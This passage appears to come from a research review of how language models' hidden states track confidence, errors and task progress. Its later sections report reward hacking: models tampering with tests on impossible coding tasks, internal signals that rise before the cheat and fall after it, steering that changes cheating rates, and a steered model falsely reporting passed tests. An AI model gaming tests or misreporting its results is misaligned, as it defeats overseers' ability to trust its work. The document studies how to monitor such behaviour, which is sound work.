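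The first four interventions had little or no effect at the next token, so disturbing an arbitrary part of the prompt does not explain the results. The researchers built the steering direction only from questions the model had answered correctly, so it could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. In the swap experiment, they compared each result with a swap between questions that had similar ratings, to account for the disruption that any hidden state from another question would cause.

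Steering at the final colon also changed the ratings, but it worked best in layers 30–35. This fits the idea that the model stores an evaluation just after the answer and reads it out later. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token. In a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, mostly in layers 30–36.

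In the full prompt, blocking that direct route had no effect. The information may have traveled through the many tokens in between, since blocking every later token's access to the line break changed about 20% of ratings. Patching and ablation also had only partial effects. The evidence supports cached retrieval as one important route to a rating, but other routes may contribute.

Kumaran and colleagues then ran a nested comparison to test what predicted the stated rating. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the variance, together explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. The ratings therefore depend on much more than how readily the model produced the answer. In people, too, the time taken to reach an answer was only weakly related to how right it felt.

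A richer evaluation is not necessarily more accurate. The average token probability predicted whether an answer was correct slightly better than the stated rating did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71). If a probe outperformed a stated rating, both might still draw on the same internal evaluation, with the rating reflecting only part of it.

The patching and swap results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, ablating the line break had no effect, probably because information about confidence was also spread across the written reasoning.

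*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stored evaluation also helps the model recognize mistakes. Gemma always chose the most likely token when answering, and later judged whether its answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Token probability predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, token probability predicted the verdicts no better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with a first-order account.

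The hidden state just after the answer predicted the verdicts even better. Among wrong answers, its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for a combination of output measures. But the target was the model's own verdict, so the high score mostly means that a probe could read the verdict before the model gave it. A stricter test used actual correctness as the target, on 856 wrong answers that the model went on to change. The hidden state predicted which new answers would be correct with a modest AUROC of 0.61, while the output measures did no better than chance.

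### Detecting a bad input without predicting failure

An internal signal can be much clearer than output confidence and still not predict failure. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) created 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, in which later steps depend on earlier results. They made 900 corrupted versions by replacing an earlier result with a wrong value, such as one ten times too large, and carrying the mistake forward. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

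A probe distinguished corrupted inputs from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. On a type of error missing from its training data, its AUROC was still at least 0.92. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. But the same probe was no better than chance at predicting which corrupted inputs would spoil the final answer, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

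The probe therefore detected a problem in the text but did not measure how likely the model was to fail because of it. An overseer could still use the probe to choose which inputs to check, although the wrong values were visible and another model might have found them by redoing the arithmetic. The researchers had trained the probe to recognize corruption, so a probe trained on failures might have predicted them better.

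When asked to rate their confidence, the models almost always gave one of two values. Goel and colleagues report that answers were wrong about equally often at both values, and they describe stated confidence as a coarse filter for whether an answer looks plausible. This is hard to assess because they do not report the error rate for each value.

The failure test has limits too. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the one model that used it solved 13%, so there were few correct answers for the corruption to spoil. The formula for failure also puts problems that a model got wrong even with clean input in the same group as those where it recovered from the corruption, which could hide a weak relationship.

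Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections. Having the model redo the previous step cut the share of corrupted problems that the probe flagged from nearly all to about a third, but it made almost as many correct answers wrong as it fixed. Generating several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest probe reading worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed four answers and made none wrong, but four is too few to establish that the method is safe.

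## Separating how an attempt is going from how hard the problem is

A probe can predict very well which attempts will fail without detecting how they are going. If a test mixes easy and hard problems, the probe only has to recognize the hard ones. When researchers compare attempts at the same problem, signals from the first few tokens of reasoning are usually weak or absent, and signals from near the answer are only modestly better.

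### Why a pooled score can mislead

Suppose a model attempts each problem in a set once. Half the problems are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A score of 1 for every easy problem and 0 for every hard one doesn't depend on anything that happens during an attempt. The table shows how pairs of one successful and one failed attempt contribute to this score's AUROC, with ties counting half.

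| Successful attempt | Failed attempt | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 |
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | ½ |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | ½ |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 |

The ties make up 18% of pairs and earn half credit, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Bulut's *It's the Problem, Not the Path* gives a formula for where such scores come from. Some pairs of a successful and a failed attempt share a problem, and the rest do not. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then the AUROC over all pairs is a weighted average:

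pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

A score that depends only on the problem is the same for every attempt at that problem, so all its within-problem pairs are ties and its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. When the model attempts each problem only once, there are no within-problem pairs, so λ is 0 and the pooled AUROC cannot show whether a probe detects how an attempt is going.

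Collecting more attempts does not solve this on its own. With 50 easy problems, 50 hard ones and ten attempts at each, the example has 500 successes and 500 failures, or 250,000 success-failure pairs. Each problem contributes only nine pairs in which both attempts are at that problem, so λ is 900/250,000, or 0.36%. A signal that ranked attempts at the same problem perfectly, but left the ranking between problems unchanged, would raise the pooled AUROC only from 0.900 to 0.902.

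Real data are similarly lopsided. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five reasoning models answer competition mathematics and science questions many times each. For every token, they measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's most likely and twentieth most likely choices, then averaged this gap over the whole response. On average, 99% of the pairs of one right and one wrong response came from different questions. The measure had an AUROC of 0.80 on those pairs, but only 0.58 on pairs from the same question. Because same-question pairs were so rare, they barely affected the pooled AUROC, which was also 0.80.

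Part of this difference comes from which questions each comparison includes. A within-question test can use only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often, of two questions, the one with the higher success rate had the higher average certainty. This fell from 0.74 on all questions to 0.67 on the questions with mixed results. The within-question AUROC was 0.62 when each question counted equally, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

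Human confidence ratings have the same weakness. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) reanalyzed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast patch. The software kept adjusting the contrast so that people were right about 71% of the time, which mixed easier and harder trials. The AUROC of people's confidence was 0.034 higher and their M-ratio was 0.18 higher over all trials than over trials at a single contrast, although their accuracy was about the same. The M-ratio corrects for how well people perform, but not for a mixture of difficulties.

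### Signals from the first tokens

David (2025) reported in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* that a probe could predict success after four tokens of reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84. The model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 750 easy and 750 hard mathematics problems once each. It solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones, so these data closely resemble the example above. A score based only on the easy or hard label would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

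The probe used more than this label, because it still reached 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. But difficulty also varies within each group, and David had no baseline that used only the question. The solutions also had a 512-token limit, so the probe may have predicted some failures by recognizing problems that need longer solutions.

Bulut measured how high an AUROC can get from problem difficulty alone, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to 91,573 problems. Each solution's score was the success rate of the model's other solutions to the same problem, so it used no information from the solution itself. For 92% of the problems, that rate came from only one other solution. The AUROC was still 0.873. On 64 science questions that a Llama model had answered 256 times each, the same method reached 0.917.

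Published probes of models' reasoning have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. Bulut's result means that a score in this range is not evidence that a probe detects anything beyond difficulty. It does not prove that these probes detect only difficulty, especially since AUROC depends on how much difficulty varies within each dataset.

A closer test used a public set of 128 mathematics problems, each with 256 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. Bulut trained a probe much like David's and computed its pooled AUROC on eight solutions per problem. The within-problem test used all 256 solutions to each of the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare.

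| Tokens of reasoning | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled AUROC matched David's, but the same probe was at chance among attempts at the same problem. The 95% interval for the average within-problem AUROC ran from 0.47 to 0.53, so any signal is probably too weak to be useful. The pooled AUROC dropped quickly as the model wrote more. Bulut suggests that the first tokens' hidden states still carry information about the prompt, and that this information fades as the reasoning continues.

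A probe trained across problems could miss information that distinguishes attempts at the same problem. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. Its AUROC was still at chance after four tokens and reached 0.56 after 32. Bulut also trained separate probes on each of the 22 problems. After four tokens, only three of these worked well, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of those problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered with hardly any reasoning. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

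These results come from one model and only from mathematics. Bulut also recomputed the hidden states with a compressed version of the model, whose most likely next token matched the original text about 91% of the time. Recomputing them this way could have obscured a subtle signal.

Bulut also fixed the plan in advance for another test, which used two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used each problem's difficulty rating and topic, simple features of its text, and which model was answering. Adding 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, such as how uncertain the next-token predictions were and how much the hidden states changed, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the test found no reliable improvement but did not rule out a large one.

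This null result is much weaker evidence than the within-problem comparison. It comes from 33 attempts at 17 problems, and the baseline already ranked all of Gemma's attempts correctly, leaving nothing to improve. The 15 summaries were also computed with fixed formulas, so a probe trained on the full hidden states might have found more.

### Comparing answers to the same question

Kirin's study of a looped model gives a more positive result. Across questions, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning added little to simpler predictors. But when Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same logic question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs from questions it had not been trained on. Token probabilities and question features did so in 52%. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the probe's success.

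A wider analysis included every available pair and always scored them with a probe that had not trained on their question.

| Model and task | Pairs | Right answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, first set of logic questions | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Main model, second set of logic questions | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Main model, grade-school mathematics | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
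| Related model, second set of logic questions | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

The effect is clear only for one model on one kind of task. Even there, the probe may mostly detect that the model is answering early. In 78% of the pairs in the second set, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. A simple classifier that used the words in the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so an overseer could have found the warning in the text.

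Kirin and Bulut therefore disagree less than their main results suggest. Across problems, both measured only a small gain from adding early signals to a baseline that included features of the question. Both also found that the model answered sooner in some failed attempts than in successful ones, which is consistent with rushing but does not prove it. These quick failures may just be more common on short logic puzzles with three possible answers than on competition mathematics.

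Hidden states from the end of the reasoning are more informative. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on the last token before the answer to a factual question and tested it on ten answers to each question. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for another. These scores are above chance, but 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled AUROCs on the individual datasets. They are also no better than scoring each answer by how often the model gave it. Using the probe to choose among answers worked about as well as a majority vote.

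Token probabilities show a similar pattern over time. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, certainty early in a response helped predict which questions the model would get right, but was close to chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Certainty over the tokens of the final answer distinguished them with an average AUROC of 0.63. The researchers used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight each response's vote. Compared with a majority vote among 256 responses, this cut generated tokens by 82% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. The reduction in tokens came from using early certainty, which lowered accuracy slightly, but weighting the votes more than made up for that loss.

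Stated confidence can also carry information beyond difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts at questions with the same difficulty score. Across nine benchmarks and four models, stated confidence distinguished right attempts from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.74. This is a looser control than comparing attempts at the same question, because two questions with the same score can still differ in difficulty for a particular model.

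Probes have also predicted whether an intermediate answer is right. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that these predictions were most accurate just before the model wrote the answer. Bulut expects the results to be much weaker when measured against a question-only baseline and in a within-problem test.

### Different ways to fail

Two failed attempts at the same problem may call for different responses. If another attempt would probably succeed, the model should try again. If the attempt took a wrong turn, the model could go back to just before that turn. If the problem is beyond the model, more attempts will not help. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can tell these cases apart.

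They defined the cases by continuation value, the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from a given step. To estimate it, they cut a failed solution off at that step, had the model finish it 8 or 16 times, and counted the successes. They then calculated the best value still to come,

V*ₜ = the highest continuation value at step t or any later step

and treated an attempt as lost once V*ₜ was 0.1 or less. An invented example shows how this works with eight continuations at each point.

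| Failed attempt | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | Capability gap |
| B | 4/8 | 5/8 | 0/8 | 3/8 | 0/8 | Lost at step 8 |
| C | 5/8 | 4/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 2/8 | Near miss |

Attempt A had no realistic chance of succeeding even before the model started reasoning. Attempt C could still have succeeded at the end, so its failure was partly bad luck. Attempt B had no successful continuations at step 4, but it counts as lost only at step 8, because some continuations from step 6 succeeded.

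In most of the attempts described as "lost at one step", the best value still to come was already low just before the decisive step. Many may have declined gradually until they crossed the threshold, so the description can suggest a more sudden mistake than the data support.

Subhnil and colleagues applied this method to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. About 53% of the larger model's failures were capability gaps, 38% were lost at one step and 9% were near misses. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using 11 features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

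The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would need to beat this baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and the probe fell short. Adding its score to the text features still raised their AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, a small but reliable gain, so the probe was not redundant.

The probe counted as missing a failure if it gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

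| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

These high rates depend partly on the cutoff. The larger model was right on about 83% of attempts, so even a well-calibrated probe would rarely estimate a chance of success below 50%. An overseer could catch more failures with a stricter cutoff, but would also get more false alarms.

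The cutoff alone does not explain the difference between types. For the larger model, the probe rated an attempt lost at one step as more likely to be right than a near miss in 76% of pairs. Attempts that were beyond saving were therefore less likely to trigger a warning than those where trying again could help. But much of the difference reflects other features of the attempts. Controlling for the starting success rate, length, difficulty and position of the answer reduced the gap in miss rates from 35 percentage points to 12 for the larger model, and from 22 to 4 for the smaller.

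The order reversed when Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, this time labeling failed attempts with the success rates of their continuations. This probe gave attempts lost at one step the higher score in only 40% of pairs. The labels would encourage this, since a near miss by definition still has some successful continuations at the end. The two probes also differed in other ways, including their training schedules, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Either way, an overseer cannot identify the type of failure from one probe's low score.

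Finding the step at which an attempt was lost proved even harder. These steps typically come about 70% to 75% of the way through. For the smaller model, a rule that always picks a point at a fixed fraction of the solution's length came within two steps of the right one in 47% of cases. A probe trained for this task averaged 46%, and none of its ten training runs beat the rule. For the larger model, the only probe tested reached 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

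The model's internal state might still contain this information. Averaging five of the probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the experiment, though not reliably in the other. The labels were noisy because each came from only a few continuations. A processing error also made the probe read slightly too early in the text, and for about half of the solutions it took the final step's reading from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues think the noisy labels are the more serious problem.

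### Checks for a claimed signal

Five checks can separate information about an attempt from simpler explanations.

| Check | What to compare | Simpler explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Question-only baseline | The probe with a predictor that uses only the question | The probe recognizes hard questions |
| Within-problem test | Successful and failed attempts at the same problem | The probe detects only difficulty |
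| Text baseline | The probe with a classifier that reads the same text | The warning is visible in the writing |
| Length baseline | The probe with the length of the attempt | Long or short attempts fail more often |
| Unseen problems | Performance on problems absent from training | The probe has learned particular problems |

A question-only baseline should include whatever could give the answer away in that dataset. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that combine easy questions about events before a model's training ended with questions about later events. A probe can do well on such a test just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. To prevent this, the study added obscure questions about earlier events that the model also got wrong. A probe on the end of the prompt is an even stronger baseline, because it can use anything the model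 has computed about the question. When Kirin added one, the first 48 tokens of reasoning still raised the AUROC by about 0.05.

Within-problem tests hold difficulty constant, but they exclude problems that the model always solves or always fails. Only 22 of the 128 problems in Bulut's dataset had enough of both successes and failures. For a problem that the model never solves, an overseer has to rely on comparisons with other problems.

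The strength of the text baseline matters too. On Kirin's first set of logic questions, a classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.64, well below the probe's 0.76. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens reached 0.77. Compared only with the word-frequency classifier, the probe would have seemed to detect information that the text did not contain.

Output length alone can be a strong predictor. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that it reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark. Its meaning can depend on the comparison. Kirin notes that longer solutions go wrong more often across questions, but that when the question was the same, the wrong answer usually came sooner. Pooling data can hide such reversals. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026)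 warns that pooling can make the worse of two confidence measures look better. It compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

To test on unseen problems, researchers have to divide the data by problem instead of by attempt. Subhnil and colleagues tried both. When they divided by attempt, 98% of the test solutions shared a problem with a training solution. The AUROC rose only from 0.814 to 0.817 for the smaller model. But after controls, the difference in miss rates between attempts lost at one step and near misses rose from 4 to 9 percentage points.

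## Following an unsolved task while the model works

While a language model works on a long task, its internal signals can track how the work is going. In several models, these signals rise as failed attempts accumulate, and in some they rise further before the model cheats. But in the open model with the clearest pattern, the signal falls after the model cheats, even though the problem is still unsolved. A low signal can therefore mean that the model is treating the task as finished, whether or not it is.

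### Reading whether the program works

Noticing a failure and recovering from it are different abilities. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that coding agents often miss their own mistakes but recover because feedback exposes them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their mistakes but stay stuck without such feedback.

The most direct way to look for a signal that a task is still unsolved is to train a probe to predict, at each step, whether the goal has been met. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 attempts at 1,231 software tasks. They ran the tests on every version of the program and trained probes to predict from the agent's hidden states whether the current version passed. On tasks absent from training, the probes reached AUROCs of up to 0.83 for one model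 and 0.73 for the other, compared with 0.5 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

The scores pool many tasks, however, so they may partly reflect how hard each task is. A probe could also learn to predict failure at early steps, because the program is broken when the agent starts. Silva and colleagues trained other probes to predict the program's state many steps ahead. At 50 steps ahead, these probes had AUROCs of about 0.52 and 0.60 on the two sets of tasks. Silva and colleagues take such predictions as a sign that agents represent edits they have not yet made, but task difficulty would also predict outcomes that far ahead. A stricter test would compare working and broken versions of the same program at similar stages of the task.

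*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) describes another sign of failure. The hidden states in failing runs reversed direction and settled too early across four kinds of multi-turn task.

### Building a direction from stories

Researchers can avoid some of these shortcuts by building a direction from text unrelated to the agent's tasks, then checking whether it activates during those tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion directions this way. For each of 171 emotion words, they used 12 stories on each of 100 topics.

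In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to tasks that are going badly. Their corpus contains 1,774 short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. In some stories, each step works roughly as expected. In others, fixes break something else and the remaining work grows. For example, one repair stops a program from crashing but makes other tests time out, and undoing the repair does not help. The model writing the stories was told never to state how the task was going and to leave out all emotion. None of the stories involved cheating.

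The direction is the difference between two averages:

v = average hidden state (going badly) − average hidden state (going well)

This difference could also pick up style or subject matter. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore took the main patterns of variation in neutral dialogues and removed them from v. If u is one of these patterns, scaled to length 1, removing it means replacing v with

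v − (u·v)u

For example, if v is (3, 1, 2) and u is (1, 0, 0), the result is (0, 1, 2). The researchers call the final direction "task badness". They measure how far a hidden state extends along it, as a percentage of the hidden state's length (norm). They built a separate direction for each of three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B.

In Qwen, the direction separated new stories of the two kinds almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. This is a weak test, since the new stories came from the same instructions. A better test varied two numbers in a message, the number of times a fix had failed the tests and the number of seconds the test run had taken. The reading rose with the number of failures and leveled off at about ten. Raising the number of seconds had no comparable effect, so the direction does not simply respond to large numbers. Sofroniew and colleagues had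 used the same idea with a message about taking Tylenol, and the "afraid" reading rose as the dose increased to dangerous levels.

Researchers can also pass a direction through the model's final step to see which words it makes more likely. In Qwen, the task badness direction made words for trying and being unable more likely, and words such as "finished" and "no error" less likely. The "desperate" direction instead made words for panic and helplessness more likely.

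These checks support the name, but the message about failed fixes revealed that the model was failing. A direction could respond strongly to such messages without containing any independent information about whether the program works.

### The rise before cheating

Impossible tasks make it easy to study failure, because every honest attempt fails. They also encourage reward hacking, meeting a task's measured goal, such as passing its tests, without doing what was intended. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one example, the "desperate" reading was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating.

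Steering toward "desperate" made this model cheat more often, sometimes while its reasoning looked calm. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives the range of cheating rates as 5% to 70%. Steering toward "calm" reduced cheating. Subtracting "calm" increased it about as much as adding "desperate" did, but the reasoning then contained outbursts in capital letters. An overseer who judged the model's state by its tone would have noticed the loss of "calm" but could have missed the added "desperate".

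Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tracked task badness in Qwen on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict one another, so the honest outcome is to report that the task cannot be done. They compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated with 48 in which it failed honestly. Task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the hidden-state norm over the ten turns before the cheat, but by only 0.2 percentage points over a matched stretch of the honest runs. The two groups began to diverge about five turns before the cheat.

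The change in the reading within a run was more informative than its level. In 85% of the cheating runs, the reading was higher in the three turns before the cheat than it had been ten to twenty turns earlier. The size of this rise separated cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77. An alarm set at the level where cheating runs cheated would also have gone off in 73% of the honest runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues interpret task badness as pressure that makes cheating more likely but doesn't trigger it at a fixed level.

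The AUROC may overstate how well the signal works as a warning. The researchers lined up the cheating runs at the moment of the cheat, which nobody watching a live agent would know in advance. Activation along the guilt and shame directions also rose before the cheat, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74. This suggests that some of the signal's rise may come from the model already considering a forbidden action in its reasoning, rather than from the failures themselves. The runs come from only one or two tasks per model, which limits how much differences in difficulty could explain but also how far the result generalizes.

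Jhaveri and colleagues provide some evidence from tasks other than impossible coding. They repeatedly rejected the answers of an older model, Gemma 3 27B, then gave it a chance to break a rule, make a false claim or give up. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Readings along "frustration" and "desperation" directions, taken just before that chance, helped predict misbehavior even after the researchers adjusted for the number of rejections. A one-standard-deviation increase along either direction multiplied the odds of misbehavior by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. A rating of how frustrated the model's written reply sounded did not predict misbehavior. The effect is small and comes from a secondary analysis, but this kind of result would be a reason to read internal signals.

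### The fall afterward

In Qwen, task badness peaked at 6.5% in the turn after the model first tampered with the tests. By the last three turns, it had fallen to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. In runs where the model kept failing without cheating, it was still 5.6% at the end. The "desperate" reading in Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a similar course and fell once the cheat had passed the tests.

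The cheat had not solved the user's problem, so a signal that tracked the user's goal would have stayed high, as task badness did in the honest runs. In Qwen, task badness therefore seems to track whether the model is treating the task as finished. People's false insights are similar, since a wrong answer can feel almost as much like a discovery as a right one.

After a successful cheat, the agent reads a message that the tests have passed. The signal could be following that message, so "closure" may be too generous a description. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment in which a computer secretly corrected typists' errors. They would show an agent a false "passed" message after a failed repair and a false "failed" message after a working one. If task badness followed the messages both times, it would add little to what an overseer can already read in the log.

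Under either explanation, the signal is least useful when an overseer most needs it, because a low reading could come from a real solution, a successful cheat or an error that no test has exposed. The agent that left the database tables missing might have had a low reading when it wrote its report, because it had not yet seen any evidence that its repair had failed.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also raise the concern that if cheating ends the state and earns a reward, reinforcement learning on very hard tasks might strengthen a model's tendency to cheat after repeated failure. They did not test this.

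### What happens when researchers suppress the signal

To test whether task badness contributes to cheating or just accompanies it, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen along the direction at different strengths, measured as a fraction of the hidden-state norm. They used one task on which the model nearly always cheated and another on which it cheated less often, so that an increase would be visible.

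| Steering strength | Cheating, first task | Cheating, second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | |
| −0.375 | 10% | |
| −0.25 | 39% | |
| −0.125 | 83% | |
| None | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | | 75% |
| +0.25 | | 87% |

With steering at −0.25, the model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy. In the runs without cheating, it pointed out the contradiction in 99% of its replies to a rejection and kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the limit. In the runs that still ended in cheating, it cheated later, at a median of turn 62 instead of turn 45. At +0.25, the model pointed out the contradiction just as often but stopped submitting honest fixes sooner. Moderate steering therefore seems to change how long the model persists but not its assessment of the task.

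Some of the reduction may not be specific to task badness. Subtracting a direction for nostalgia, an emotion with no obvious connection to the task, lowered cheating from 97% to 83%, although subtracting a random direction had no effect. Subtracting a direction for task impossibility lowered it to 80%, and subtracting one for desperation lowered it to 64%. Subtracting task badness had a clearly larger effect than any of these.

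Stronger steering made the model misread its own results. At −0.5, it never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. Among runs without cheating, the share of replies in which the model pointed out the contradiction dropped to 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. Measuring only the rate of cheating would have made the strongest steering look best.

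Other common checks would have missed the problem or shown only part of it. Steered at −0.5, the model solved the solvable version of the task in all 20 runs, but in that version the test does eventually pass, so a belief that it has passed ends up being correct. The model's score fell by 5.8 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and by 3.7 on a broad knowledge test, while its scores on two other benchmarks were stable. At −0.25, every benchmark score stayed within two points of normal. A fair test of this kind of steering has to include tasks that the model can solve only if it notices when something has failed.

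The steering doses were also much larger than anything that occurred naturally. Before a cheat, task badness rose by about 2.3% of the hidden-state norm, roughly a tenth of the moderate dose. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural variation in the signal probably accounts for only part of the cheating, though they note that steering at a single layer may understate the signal's role.

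### Weaker patterns in Gemma and GPT-OSS

The direction followed the reported number of failures in all three models, but its relationship to cheating varied.

| Model and task | Signal before cheating | Cheating without steering, then with the signal subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, impossible coding task | Rises clearly | 97%, then 39% |
| Gemma, impossible coding task | Rises, with a smaller separation | 42%, then 20% |
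| Gemma, business assignment | Separates only at the cheat | 35%, then 32% |
| GPT-OSS, solvable programming problem | High throughout | 19%, then 4% |

On the business assignment, a reviewer kept rejecting Gemma's work while Gemma could access a competitor's finished version. In most runs where Gemma used that version, it did so after at most one rejection, which left little time for pressure to build. The instructions did not clearly forbid using it, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it considered this a violation. The small change under steering could easily be due to chance. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness matters only when a model knowingly breaks a rule, but two tasks in one model are too few to establish that.

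In GPT-OSS, task badness separated cheating runs from honest successes but not from honest failures, so it marked runs that were in trouble without showing which would end in cheating. The steering result is also weaker than the table suggests. The researchers tested two random directions as controls. One left cheating unchanged, but the other reduced it to one case in 146 runs. That direction also made the model write three times as much and solve the problem honestly far more often. By the rule the researchers had set in advance, the effect of task badness in GPT-OSS was therefore not specific to the task badness direction.

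The drop in readings after cheating is also clearest in Qwen. On the impossible coding task, GPT-OSS's readings ended lower in runs where it cheated than in runs where it failed honestly. Gemma's readings did not drop, but its runs ended soon after the cheat, which left little time for a drop to appear.

### Directions built from feedback

Two other groups looked for a sense of progress without using stories. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 games in which the player eventually discovers the rule, and Jiang and colleagues ran them through a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In the first paragraph after the discovery, they averaged the model's hidden states before and after the point where the text satisfies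 the rule. They subtracted the first average from the second to get the value axis. On games with 25 new rules, this axis separated the text before that point from the text after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

During mathematics problems, the axis reading just before the model said whether its own solution was correct also separated confident replies from unconfident ones, with an AUROC above 0.75. The reading dropped when the model began to reconsider, with words such as "Wait". Steering toward high value made the model reconsider less often and say more often that an unfinished solution would succeed. Steering toward low value did the opposite. These results measure the model's confidence in its current approach, which may not be justified.

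Two results show how the axis can mislead. On 225 programming problems, it gave higher readings to correct code than to damaged versions. But when Jiang and colleagues shortened the variable names to single letters, which should not stop a program from working, the reading fell more than it did for real bugs. This looks like the effect of familiarity on people's confidence. In another experiment, they trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word. When asked to use that word in naming parts of a program, the copies wrote fewer comments and shorter code, as the original model did when steered toward high value, so the word apparently made them act more confident even though it had no bearing on the program.

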